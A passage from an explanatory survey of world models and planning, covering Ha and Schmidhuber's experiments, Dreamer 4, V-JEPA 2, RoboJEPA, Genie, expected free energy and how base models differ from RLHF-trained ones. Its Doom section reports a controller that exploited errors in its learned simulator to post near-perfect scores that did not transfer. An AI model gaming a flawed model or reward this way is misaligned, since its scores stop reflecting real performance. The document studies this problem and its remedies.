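Ha and Schmidhuber say that the car doesn't plan ahead, as the controller never runs the memory forward to see where a turn would lead. It uses $h$ as one more description of the present, which helps because a single frame doesn't show how the scene is changing. The comparison therefore supports the value of a better state estimate but doesn't test rollouts.

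Even the role of prediction in that estimate is uncertain. A reviewer of the version published at NeurIPS asked whether the memory needed training, since an untrained recurrent network also retains a history of its inputs. Ha and Schmidhuber's comparison removed the memory entirely, so it doesn't show whether training it helped. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019) later described a similar system that was evolved without training the visual part as an autoencoder and performed about as well. The system still came to give similar situations similar codes, because this helped the car to drive.

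### A controller that exploited its model

Ha and Schmidhuber's second experiment did use rollouts. The task was to dodge fireballs in a room from the video game *Doom* for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps, with an average of 750 steps counting as success. This time the memory also predicted whether the player would die in the next frame, so it could simulate the whole game. The controller trained entirely on the memory's predictions and then played the real game.

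In early attempts, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or that put out fireballs as they formed. These movements did not work in the actual game. The memory had been trained on random play, so its predictions were wrong in situations that random play rarely reached, and training the controller favoured any movement that led to errors that kept the player alive. The controller could also read the memory's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internals of the game engine.

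Their remedy was to make the simulation more random. A setting called temperature controls how much the sampled predictions vary:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better in the actual game than random play, which scores 210, so they had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so there was nothing to dodge. This is a plain modelling error, whereas extinguishing fireballs requires a controller that finds and exploits errors. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made such errors harder to rely on, but at 1.30 the simulation became too difficult to learn from.

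The same thing can happen in the cold room if one of the four probabilities is wrong, for example if the model gives waiting a 0.7 chance of warming a cold room when the true chance is 0.1. "Wait, wait" then has the highest predicted score, 1.40, but its true score is still 0.26. If the model instead gives waiting no chance of warming the room, "heat, wait" remains the best plan and the error does no harm. A search therefore tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates, and the more plans it compares, the more chances it has to find one. As a result, a model that is accurate on average over recorded data can still be badly wrong about the plan it scores highest.

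### Dreamer

Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder looks at each frame without using the memory (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, 2026). Dreamer, a series of agents that learn from imagined experience, combined vision and memory in one jointly trained model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human data or a hand-designed curriculum. Every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps of play.

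Dreamer 4 never plays the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play with the mouse and keyboard inputs. Training had three phases:

1. One network learns to compress video frames and reconstruct them. A second learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. The second network also learns to predict the human players' actions and the rewards for 20 different tasks.
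3. The policy practises in rollouts that start from recorded situations. The network generates what follows from the policy's actions and scores the result, and the policy shifts towards actions that did better than expected. An estimate of all future reward stands in for whatever would happen after the rollout ends.

Several details of this design guard against errors described earlier. The part that predicts future frames doesn't receive the task as input. If it did, it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds, and its predictions would then depend on what the agent was trying to do as well as on what it did. Hafner and colleagues also train the frame predictions on ordinary play and leave out the extra recordings selected because the player succeeded, since these would make the predictions too optimistic. A penalty keeps the policy close to the human players'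 behaviour, where the model is more likely to be right.

In 1,000 hour-long episodes in new worlds, Dreamer 4 obtained each item up to the stone pickaxe over 90% of the time, an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and a diamond 0.7% of the time. A vision-language model that Hafner and colleagues trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. An older imitation agent trained on about a hundred times as much data got little further than making sticks. Practice in rollouts improved Dreamer 4's initial imitation policy, with larger gains on harder items.

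An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond. People contributed part of the agent's plan through a fixed sequence of prompts that set its next task during the test. The agent also compares possible futures only during training. When it plays the game, its policy outputs each action directly, so it doesn't meet the fourth condition for planning unless its network makes a similar comparison internally.

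### Planning towards an image

The robots in this line of work compare possible futures before they move. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, began with an encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. During training, the encoder turns part of a video into numbers, and a second network predicts the numbers for the hidden parts instead of their pixels. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions don't directly account for the effects of an agent's actions, so the model is a forecaster like the one that gave 45% for the cold room.

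To fix this they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm under human control. The recordings included failures as well as successes and had no labels for task or reward. The new predictor takes the encoded image, the position of the gripper and an action, and outputs the encoded next image. The arm then chooses its movements like this:

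1. Encode the camera image and an image of the goal.
2. Draw 800 candidate actions from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Predict the encoded image that each would lead to, and score it by its distance from the encoded goal.
4. Fit a new Gaussian to the best candidates and draw again, for ten rounds.
5. Carry out the result, take a new image and start again.

This procedure is the cross-entropy method. Assran and colleagues limited each action to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were unusual in the training data and the predictions for them would have been less reliable. When they mapped the score for one reaching task, the best-scoring action had the right direction but about half the right length. An error like this matters less if the arm replans after every step.

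They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements without predicting their results. The table gives the average success rates across both laboratories.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
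| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Octo was trained on more robot data, so the amount of robot data doesn't explain the advantage. Some of the advantage may come from the encoder's video training rather than from planning, but the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

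For pick-and-place tasks, people also had to provide two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The system switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. With only the final image, a short search has the same difficulty as the system that looks one hour ahead in the cold room, because closing the gripper on a cup doesn't by itself bring the cup closer to its destination. Longer rollouts would help, but Assran and colleagues say that errors accumulate along them and that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

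Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, enlarged the predictor to as many as 8 billion parameters, from 300 million in V-JEPA 2-AC. They trained it on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Half of the training loss came from rollouts in which the model continued from its own predictions, so it learned to handle its own errors. The robots received only one image, showing the final state.

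Over more than 50,000 test episodes, most of the models' behaviour depended on their size. In a simulated kitchen, only models with at least 2 billion parameters and more than $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training could handle objects when success required a step that didn't immediately bring the scene closer to the goal. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding. On a real arm, larger models succeeded more often at grasping, lifting and placing objects.

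Zholus and colleagues also found that the error of a model's rollouts on recorded data predicts how well the model plans. This fits the idea that poor prediction held the smaller models back. It doesn't contradict the results from *Doom*, where the controller could train indefinitely against one fixed model. The robots' search is much weaker because it tests a limited number of actions at a time and gets a new image after each movement.

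### Whether planning requires reconstruction

The robots plan without reconstructing any pixels, so planning does not require reconstruction. *VJEPA* (2026) traces the idea to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who proposed that agents should plan with predicted representations. In the cold room, a planner needs to predict whether the room will be warm, but it can ignore the pattern of frost on the window because the frost does not affect the choice. Predicting pixels also takes time. Assran and colleagues ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a video generator. Choosing each action took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though V-JEPA 2-AC tested ten times as many candidates. The robot using Cosmos never picked up and placed an object successfully. However, the two models also differ in size, training data and design, so reconstruction may not explain the difference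 in success.

Reconstruction can still be a good way to train a model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* blocked either the reconstruction signal or the reward signals from shaping Dreamer's representation, and found that the agent relied mostly on reconstruction. But the experiment compared reconstruction only with learning from rewards, which are scarce. It did not test learning by predicting representations, as the JEPA models do. The experiment therefore shows that a rich training signal helps, and reconstruction is one of several such signals.

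Without reconstruction, an encoder and predictor trained together only to predict accurately can succeed by giving every image the same code, which leaves a planner unable to tell one future from another. V-JEPA 2 avoids this collapse by taking its prediction targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that even without collapse, predicting representations doesn't guarantee that they keep the information a robot needs. They therefore also train their model to infer the action taken between two successive codes and to make the codes match the robot's physical position and motion. The model succeeded in 100%, 98% and 87% of trials on three benchmark tasks, and the second of these objectives improved planning on all four tasks they tried.

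The choice of encoder also mattered in *RoboJEPA*, where enlarging the predictor steadily improved results with the encoder from V-JEPA 2.1 but not with the one from V-JEPA 2. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), reports a study in which training video models to predict rather than reconstruct made their latent variables informative about actions. Planning seems to depend on whether the representation distinguishes between futures that receive different scores. Reconstructing the input is one way to keep that information, but it also keeps a lot that planning doesn't need.

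### Video generators that respond to actions

Some video models generate each frame in response to a user's input, so the user can move through the scene as in a game. To learn this, a model normally needs recordings of the inputs, which most videos lack. Genie, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, inferred them. One network compresses the change between successive frames into one of a few codes, and another predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. The codes have to supply information that the earlier frames don't, and in videos of platform games this is largely what the player did. A user can then control the video by choosing a code for each frame. But the method doesn't distinguish actions from other unpredictable changes. In a video of the cold room, a guest opening a window could get a code just as easily as someone switching on the heater.

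Dreamer 4 instead learns from recordings of which only a few are labelled with the player's actions. Labelling 100 of the 2,541 hours improved its predictions 85% as much as labelling all of them on one measure of image similarity, and just as much on another. When the labelled recordings came only from *Minecraft*'s ordinary landscape, the model still responded fairly well to actions in two very different-looking regions that it had seen only in unlabelled video.

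Hafner and colleagues tested how faithful the simulation was by having a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14. In the best older model they tested, the player completed only 5, partly because the model added large structures that nobody had built after the player placed a few blocks. They could not test Genie 3, a later system in the Genie series, because it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button.

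In this test the simulator has a state, a transition model and rollouts. The person receives the task, judges which future is better and presses the keys. If the person leaves, the simulator can still produce frames for any sequence of inputs, but it cannot rank building a wall above walking into a lake. Dreamer 4 became an agent when Hafner and colleagues added outputs for reward and action to the same network.

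Cosmos, a video generator, is a similar case. Assran and colleagues trained it further on robot data so that it responded to actions, then added a measure of distance to a goal image and a search over actions. With these additions, Cosmos moved a real robot arm to the right position in 80% of trials, but it grasped a box in only 20% of trials and never grasped a cup.

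## How a planner scores possible futures

A robot that plans towards a goal image scores each predicted future by its distance from that image. If a cup might be behind either of two boxes, turning the camera to look doesn't bring the scene closer to the goal image, so it wouldn't improve a plan's score in a short search. Active inference scores plans by expected free energy, which also accounts for how much information each plan is expected to provide.

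A planner can't score a plan directly with variational free energy, because calculating it requires an observation. In the heated room, $F$ was 1.772 for a "cold" reading and 0.186 for a "warm" one, once the belief had settled. When the planner is deciding whether to switch on the heater, it has only a probability for each reading. It must therefore average over the observations it predicts, and *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) explains that this is why the free energy is called "expected". There is more than one way to take that average, and researchers dispute which one follows from the theory.

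### Preferences and information

Write $\pi$ for a plan. The transition model gives $q(z \mid \pi)$, the planner's belief about the future state before it observes anything there. After an observation $x$, the belief becomes $q(z \mid x)$. A separate distribution $\tilde p(x)$ gives high probability to outcomes the agent wants. For one future step, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write the score as

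$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(x,z \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(z \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde p(x, z)\big]$$

The model in the last term combines preferred outcomes with ordinary inference about states, $\tilde p(x,z) = \tilde p(x)\,q(z \mid x)$. Substituting this splits the score in two:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{q(x \mid \pi)}\big[\ln \tilde p(x)\big]}_{\text{preference cost}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(x \mid \pi)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z \mid \pi)\big)}_{\text{information gain}}$$

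The preference cost is the average surprise of the predicted outcomes, measured against the preferences. The information gain is how much the observation is expected to change the planner's belief. Lower scores are better, and information gain lowers the score, so a plan can make up for a poor outcome by being informative. For longer plans, the planner adds up the scores of the steps.

### A prize and a cue

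A prize is equally likely to be in the left or right arm of a corridor. If the agent enters the correct arm, it gets the prize, and if it enters the other, it gets a loss. Entering an arm is final, and the outcome repeats at every later step. The agent can instead spend a step reading a cue that always shows the correct side, but it gets nothing during that step. The agent's preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes, with 0.8 on the prize, 0.15 on nothing and 0.05 on a loss. It has no preference about which way the cue points.

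Entering an arm straight away has a preference penalty of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.8 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.05 = 1.609$. The outcome reveals where the prize was, so the belief moves from 0.5 to certainty and the information gain is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Reading the cue has a preference penalty of $-\ln 0.15 = 1.897$ and the same information gain.

| Plan | Preference cost | Information gain | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
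| One step: enter an arm | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| One step: read the cue | 1.897 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| Two steps: enter an arm and stay | 3.219 | 0.693 | 2.526 |
| Two steps: read the cue, enter the correct arm | 2.120 | 0.693 | 1.427 |

Entering an arm scores better over one step, but going to the cue first scores better over two, because the agent can react to what it learns. If the agent had to fix both moves in advance, such as "cue, left", the preference cost would be 3.507 and $G$ would be 2.813, worse than entering an arm at once. The information gain is the same in all four rows, so a planner that compared only preference costs would make the same choices. A planner that can choose among rules, and not just fixed sequences, may therefore seek information simply because it will use it later.

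The information term does change the choice when the planner doesn't look far enough ahead to see how information would help it later. Suppose the agent minds a loss more, with preferences of 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, and can also wait for a step. Over one step, entering an arm scores 2.414 on preferences alone, while waiting and reading the cue both score 1.661, where lower is better. A planner that uses only this score has no reason to choose the cue over waiting, and could wait forever. With the information term, the cue scores 0.968 and waiting still scores 1.661, so the agent reads the cue, plans again and enters the correct arm.

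However, the information-gain term counts any information about the model's hidden states, whether or not it is useful. Suppose the model has the first set of preferences and an extra room containing one of eight equally likely paintings. Looking at the painting has an information gain of $\ln 8$, or 2.079 nats. A plan to look at it and then enter an arm at random scores 0.734, which beats the 1.427 for the cue, although the agent then misses the prize half the time. The designer can correct this by leaving the painting out of the model or by strengthening the preferences. Doubling the logarithms of the preferences puts the cue ahead again, by 3.547 to 4.240 (apart from a constant that both plans share). The balance between exploring and reaching preferred outcomes therefore depends on how the designer scales the preferences, even though one formula contains both.

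### Whether the score follows from free energy

Supporters of active inference often argue that expected free energy needs no separate justification. In their view, an organism minimises free energy, and its choice of plans must do so too. It must therefore expect to choose plans that minimise free energy in the future. Since future observations are uncertain, it can only minimise the expected value.

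Millidge and colleagues accept this reasoning for the sake of argument, but deny that the result is $G$. If we take the formula for $F$, apply it to a future step and average over the predicted observations, we get what they call the free energy of the future:

$$F_{\text{future}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(x,z \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(z \mid x) - \ln \tilde p(x,z)\big]$$

The first term of $F_{\text{future}}$ contains the belief after the observation, as in $F$, but $G$ uses the belief before the observation instead. The argument fails at this substitution because nothing in it justifies the change. The two formulas differ by exactly the information gain, so $G = F_{\text{future}} - \text{information gain}$, and the drive to explore comes from the definition of $G$.

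The free energy of the future is never below the preference cost, which is the expected surprise, just as variational free energy is never below surprise. But $G$ is normally below the preference cost. For example, an arm can have a $G$ of 0.916 and a preference cost of 1.609. Minimising $G$ can therefore widen the gap between $G$ and expected surprise, so a theory in which organisms should only minimise surprise doesn't imply that they should minimise $G$.

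Millidge and colleagues go further and say the free energy of the future discourages exploration. They rewrite it as an accuracy term plus, rather than minus, the information gain, and conclude that an agent minimising it would explore as little as possible. This is true when two plans have equal accuracy terms, but a more informative plan usually has a better accuracy term too. In the prize example, with exact inference, the two effects cancel, leaving only the preference terms, so information as such doesn't change the free energy of the future. Over two steps, an agent that can react to the cue would still read it. Millidge and colleagues analysed single steps, and they suspect that deriving the best way to explore would require connecting several steps and modelling how the agent learns.

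The criticism of $G$ also affects replies to the dark room problem. It doesn't refute the reply of Seth and colleagues, that exploring now makes later errors smaller, because that reply relies on later steps rather than on a separate information term. A reply that relies on the information term needs some other justification for that term.

As an alternative, Millidge and colleagues propose the free energy of the expected future, the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants:

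$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x,z \mid \pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(x,z)\big)$$

It contains the same information gain as $G$. Once the observation is known, it reduces to variational free energy, so one objective can cover both perception and planning. It also uses an unbiased model for predictions and a biased one for preferences, which avoids the question of how an agent could predict accurately with only an optimistic model.

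Minimising a divergence means matching the preferred distribution, which can lead an agent to choose a lottery over a certain prize. Suppose the agent's preferences assign 80% to a prize, 15% to nothing and 5% to a loss, and a lottery produces those outcomes with the same probabilities, purely by chance. The lottery's divergence is zero, while the certain prize scores 0.223. Lower scores are better, so the agent picks the lottery. Under $G$, the certain prize also scores 0.223 but the lottery scores 0.613, so the agent takes the prize. Millidge and colleagues regard the extra attraction to uncertain outcomes as a second exploratory drive, but this lottery offers nothing to learn. A designer who uses the divergence objective should therefore give the preferred outcome a probability close to 1.

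### Planning by assuming success

Control as inference is a related approach from reinforcement learning. It adds a yes-or-no variable for success, and success is more probable after outcomes with a higher reward. To find a plan, the planner treats success as already observed and uses standard inference methods to work out which actions probably led to it.

However, conditioning on success also distorts the planner's beliefs about luck. Suppose the probability of success after each outcome in the prize example is 0.8, 0.15 or 0.05, and the planner conditions on success at both steps. Entering an arm and staying there succeeds with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05^2) = 0.321$. Reading the cue and then entering the correct arm succeeds with probability $0.15 \times 0.8 = 0.12$. The planner therefore prefers to enter an arm at once, and it is 99.6% sure that the arm it picks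 has the prize, because success would otherwise be very unlikely. Decision Transformer has the same flaw because it conditions on a high reward.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) call this optimistic inference in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They credit the fullest analysis of it to *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which starts from the premise that an agent can't manipulate the randomness in its environment. Adding entropy terms to the objective corrects the problem by making the inference maximise expected reward. In the prize example, this means keeping the odds on the prize at one half and averaging the logarithms of the preferences, as the preference cost does. The cue then scores better again, at 2.120 against 3.219.

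Nuijten and colleagues object that the usual forms of planning as inference maximise expected utility and have no principled way to seek information, which limits them when the agent can't see everything. The prize example suggests that this objection is too broad. It applies to planners that commit to a fixed sequence of actions or look only a short way ahead, but a planner that scores futures by preferences alone can still choose the cue if it looks two steps ahead and can react to what it observes.

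The approaches are closely related. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper with the same title, show that leaving the information terms out of expected free energy gives KL control, an established method for steering a system towards preferred states. Leaving out the preferences gives Bayesian experimental design, in which a scientist chooses the experiment expected to provide the most information.

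### Putting the score into the priors

De Vries and colleagues accept expected free energy as the score and ask whether ordinary variational inference can find the plans that minimise it. Earlier methods used purpose-built algorithms. Sophisticated inference, for example, searches a tree of possible futures and computes what the agent would believe at each branch. De Vries and colleagues think such algorithms fit badly with a theory in which all processing is supposed to come from minimising variational free energy. They also want a single process because a robot that plans in small steps, each lowering free energy, can stop at any time and use the best plan so far.

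Their version of the score uses preferences over states, $\hat p(z)$, instead of over outcomes:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \pi)\,\|\,\hat p(z)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \pi)}\big[H[q(x \mid z)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations are in the states that the plan reaches. A cue that always points the right way has an ambiguity of zero, and one that is right only 60% of the time has an ambiguity of 0.673 nats. A third term, novelty, lowers the score of plans from which the agent would learn about the model's parameters, such as how reliable the cue is. Millidge and colleagues describe the versions with preferences over outcomes and over states as mathematically equivalent, whereas de Vries and colleagues treat them as distinct cost functions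 with similar aims.

The proof multiplies the predictive model $p(x,z,\pi)$ by the preferences and by two "epistemic priors":

$$r(\pi) \propto e^{H[q(z \mid \pi)]}, \qquad r(z) \propto e^{-H[q(x \mid z)]}$$

The first favours plans that leave the future state open, so a plan equally likely to lead to either of two states gets twice the weight of one certain to lead to a single state. The second favours states that produce predictable observations, so standing in front of the unreliable cue gets about half the weight of standing in front of the perfect one.

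When we take the free energy of this enlarged model, each factor in it contributes its negative logarithm. The first epistemic prior contributes $-H[q(z \mid \pi)]$, which together with the preferences makes up the risk. The second contributes the ambiguity. What remains is the divergence of the planner's beliefs from the predictive model:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(\pi)}[G(\pi)] + \text{complexity} + \text{constant}$$

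Another epistemic prior produces the novelty term in the same way. Minimising $F$ then gives each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-G - C - P}$, where $C$ is the plan's complexity and $P$ is the negative logarithm of its prior probability. If $C$ and $P$ are equal for all plans, the earlier two-step scores of 1.427 for the cue plan and 2.526 for entering the left arm at once make the cue plan three times as probable. With entering the right arm at once as the third option, the probabilities are 60% for the cue plan and 20% for each arm.

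*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) uses this result to support the claim that choosing plans by expected free energy introduces no new principle and follows from standard variational inference "under the modeling commitments described above". The claim depends mostly on those commitments. An ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts, but these priors contain entropies of $q$, the distribution that inference adjusts, and have exactly the form needed to produce $G$. The theorem shows that one optimisation can find plans with low expected free energy, which is useful to an engineer. It doesn't show why an organism should have these priors, so it leaves the objection of Millidge and colleagues largely unanswered.

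The 2025 paper is theoretical. Nuijten and colleagues later tested the method in a T-shaped maze with a cue, a maze with random transitions, and DoorKey, a grid world that the agent only partly sees. They report that the epistemic priors produced information-seeking behaviour, and that the method could run on DoorKey, unlike existing table-based active inference methods. In the random maze, inference over policies outperformed inference over fixed plans, which fits the poor score of "cue, left" in the prize example. They call the priors "necessary and sufficient" for the information gathering that distinguishes active inference from standard planning as inference. Planners in general don't need these priors, because an agent with only preferences can also choose to read a cue.

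### An agent that kept choosing "down"

The examples so far gave the planner a correct model with a few hidden states. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) tested the score in agents that learned everything from images with neural networks. The task used dSprites, a set of simple images that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart. The agent could move the shape up, down, left or right, and had to take squares to the bottom-left corner and the other shapes to the bottom-right. When a shape crossed the bottom edge, the reward was positive near the correct corner, zero in the middle and negative near the wrong corner. If it hadn't crossed after 50 actions, the trial ended with a reward of −1.

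They built the agent up one part at a time so that they could locate any fault:

1. A variational autoencoder encoded the images, and the agent took random actions.
2. A hidden Markov model added a transition network, but the agent still took random actions.
3. A critic, a network that scores each action in the present state, then took over the choice of actions.
4. A policy network approximated the posterior over actions, which completed the agent.

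Champion and colleagues describe the first three stages in detail in a revised version subtitled *a contrarian information gatherer*. Each agent trained for 500,000 iterations. The first two learned to reconstruct the images well, and the hidden Markov model could also generate plausible sequences. But both received a total reward of about −7,000 because they acted at random.

Champion and colleagues trained one version of the critic to predict future reward and another to predict expected free energy. They tried three ways of choosing an action: always taking the best-scoring one, sampling in proportion to exponentiated scores, and usually taking the best one but sometimes a random one, with less randomness as training went on. With the last method, the agent that maximised reward solved the task and outperformed three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. It also succeeded when it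 always took the best-scoring action, but failed when it sampled in proportion to exponentiated scores. The agent that minimised expected free energy failed with all three ways of choosing an action. It soon chose "down" almost every time.

The two agents differed only in the information term. In the code, the score for an action $a$ was approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z' \mid z, a)\,\|\,q(z' \mid x')\big) - \psi r$$

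Here $z'$ is the next latent state, $x'$ is the next image, $r$ is the reward and $\psi$ sets the strength of the preferences. The divergence compares the transition network's prediction with the encoder's output after the next image arrives. Since the agent minimises the score, it favours actions whose results it already predicts well. Choosing "down" repeatedly gave it more training data for predicting the result of "down", which lowered the divergence further. In the 2023 experiments, this agent's transition network was confident only about that action.

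The agent settled on "down" because it earns the highest average reward of any single action repeated throughout. A shape that only moves down crosses the bottom edge wherever it starts, sometimes on the correct side and sometimes on the wrong one, so the average reward is zero. Repeating any other action never takes the shape across the edge and always ends with a reward of −1.

In the earlier formula, $G$ subtracts the information gain, but the score in the code adds a divergence with the two distributions in reverse order. The change comes from an approximation. The exact formula pairs each possible state with the observations it would produce, so observing tends to raise the probability of the true state. The code loses this pairing because it draws states from the transition network and compares them with an encoding of a separately obtained image.

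Suppose a cue is right nine times in ten, so it moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 for the side it indicates. The exact formula subtracts the information gain of 0.368 nats from the preference term of 1.897, giving 1.529. The approximation in the code instead adds a divergence of 0.511 nats, giving 2.408. Lower scores are better, and waiting scores 1.897 under both formulas, so only the exact one ranks the cue above waiting.

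Champion and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation that stored every probability in a table instead of using neural networks. When the observations became less informative, the information term shrank, as it should. But when they calculated the posterior from a prior that differed from the planner's own prediction, the term could become strongly negative, and maximising it favoured making the two beliefs agree. Expected information gain can't be negative with a single prior, so the negative values come from using two different ones.

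They also measured how little of the term was enough to do harm. After 200,000 iterations of training on reward alone, adding 1% of the information term drastically reduced the reward that the agent went on to collect. In a further test they increased $\psi$, which makes the information term small by comparison:

| $\psi$ | Reward only | Expected free energy | Reward only, deeper critic | Expected free energy, deeper critic |
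|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

At $\psi = 1$, the agent minimising expected free energy scored −0.02, about the same as always choosing "down". The original critic predicted the larger rewards poorly, so Champion and colleagues added layers to it. With the deeper critic, the two agents performed almost equally well once the information term was negligible. This makes an ordinary bug elsewhere in the agent unlikely.

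These results are strong evidence against the approximation in the code, but much weaker evidence against expected free energy with a correctly calculated information gain. Champion and colleagues say that their starting definition has become typical in deep active inference, so the problem may affect other agents too. They had tried five definitions in 2023, and only the agents that maximised reward solved the task. The experiments also provide little evidence about planning by rollouts, because the critic scores each action directly and the agent doesn't simulate alternative futures before it moves.

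An earlier agent by Fountas and colleagues solved the dSprites task with expected free energy, using a tree search to look ahead. Champion and colleagues acknowledge this success but question two assumptions in the derivation of the agent's score, and they struggled to reproduce its results in another environment. They also describe a robot controller by Schneider and colleagues that maximises expected reward plus a weighted information gain about the model's parameters. Its designers set the weight directly, so they can choose how much reward the robot gives up to gain information.

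## Language models as predictors and as agents

Most of the planners described so far separate prediction from choice. Dreamer 4, for example, has one output for the next frame and another for the next action. A language model has a single output, a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are a forecast if someone compares them with an existing text. They are also a policy, because software can draw a token from them and send it to a reader or a computer. Two language models with the same network design can therefore meet different numbers of the four conditions, depending on their training and where their text goes.

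### Next-word training

Developers begin with a base model, a network that only learns to predict text people have written. For a document $x$ made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$-\ln p_\theta(x) = -\sum_t \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A standard language model has no latent variables, so training can minimise the surprise of a document directly and doesn't need the upper bound that a variational autoencoder uses.

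Suppose a document reads "The kettle is broken, so we drank water", with each word as one token. After "The kettle is", the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.7 and "broken" a probability of 0.05. The loss on "broken" is 3.0 nats, and training makes "broken" slightly more probable after those words. The model then predicts the next token from "The kettle is broken", although it would probably have written "hot". During this training, its outputs never become inputs, and they change nothing outside the computer.

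Next-word training also does not select outputs for their effects, because the loss depends only on the training documents. If people started to obey every sentence a base model wrote, training on the same documents would still produce the same model. The network therefore meets none of the four conditions during next-word training.

### Sampling from a base model

Generating text does not change a base model's weights, but each token it produces becomes part of its input. Alec Tschantz, a co-author of Millidge's critique of expected free energy, has remarked that in a sense this already closes the loop between action and perception. The model both reads from and writes to its context window, the text it can process at once. Its environment is whatever else adds text to that window, such as a person typing.

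The remark is right if the system is only the network, since each token then leaves the system and comes back. If the system includes the context window, the tokens stay inside it until someone reads them. Even if the system is only the network, nothing has selected the tokens for their effect on later tokens, so the loop is more like feedback between a microphone and a nearby loudspeaker than like a thermostat controlling temperature.

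*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, gives an influential account of base models. Earlier work on AI safety had compared agents, which pursue goals, with genies, which carry out commands, and oracles, which answer questions. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* explains Janus's claim that GPT, the series of models behind ChatGPT, was none of these. On the simulator view, a base model is more like a law of physics, which has no goal even when it governs the movements of a person who does. On this view, a base model can continue an ambitious general's speech or a soup recipe without having aims of its own. In a passage quoted in *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*, an online discussion, Janus even resists calling GPT a role-player, because the word suggests that there is someone playing the role.

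A base model ranks continuations by probability. If the prompt describes a chess game between beginners, a blunder may be more probable than the best move, and the model will often write the blunder. Like the video generators that respond to a player's keys, it can produce many futures but does not choose among them to reach a goal.

People often choose words for their effects. Someone who writes a letter of complaint wants a refund, and a base model that imitates such letters will repeat phrases that worked. But it was the writers who selected those phrases for their effects. The model also imitates the letters that failed, in proportion to how often they appear in its training data.

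### Learning from preferences

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot by continuing next-word training on sample conversations and then using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies, and a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model's training data now include its own replies, and its objective is to write replies that the second network scores highly.

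A common version also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If $r(y)$ is the score of a reply $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best distribution over replies is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

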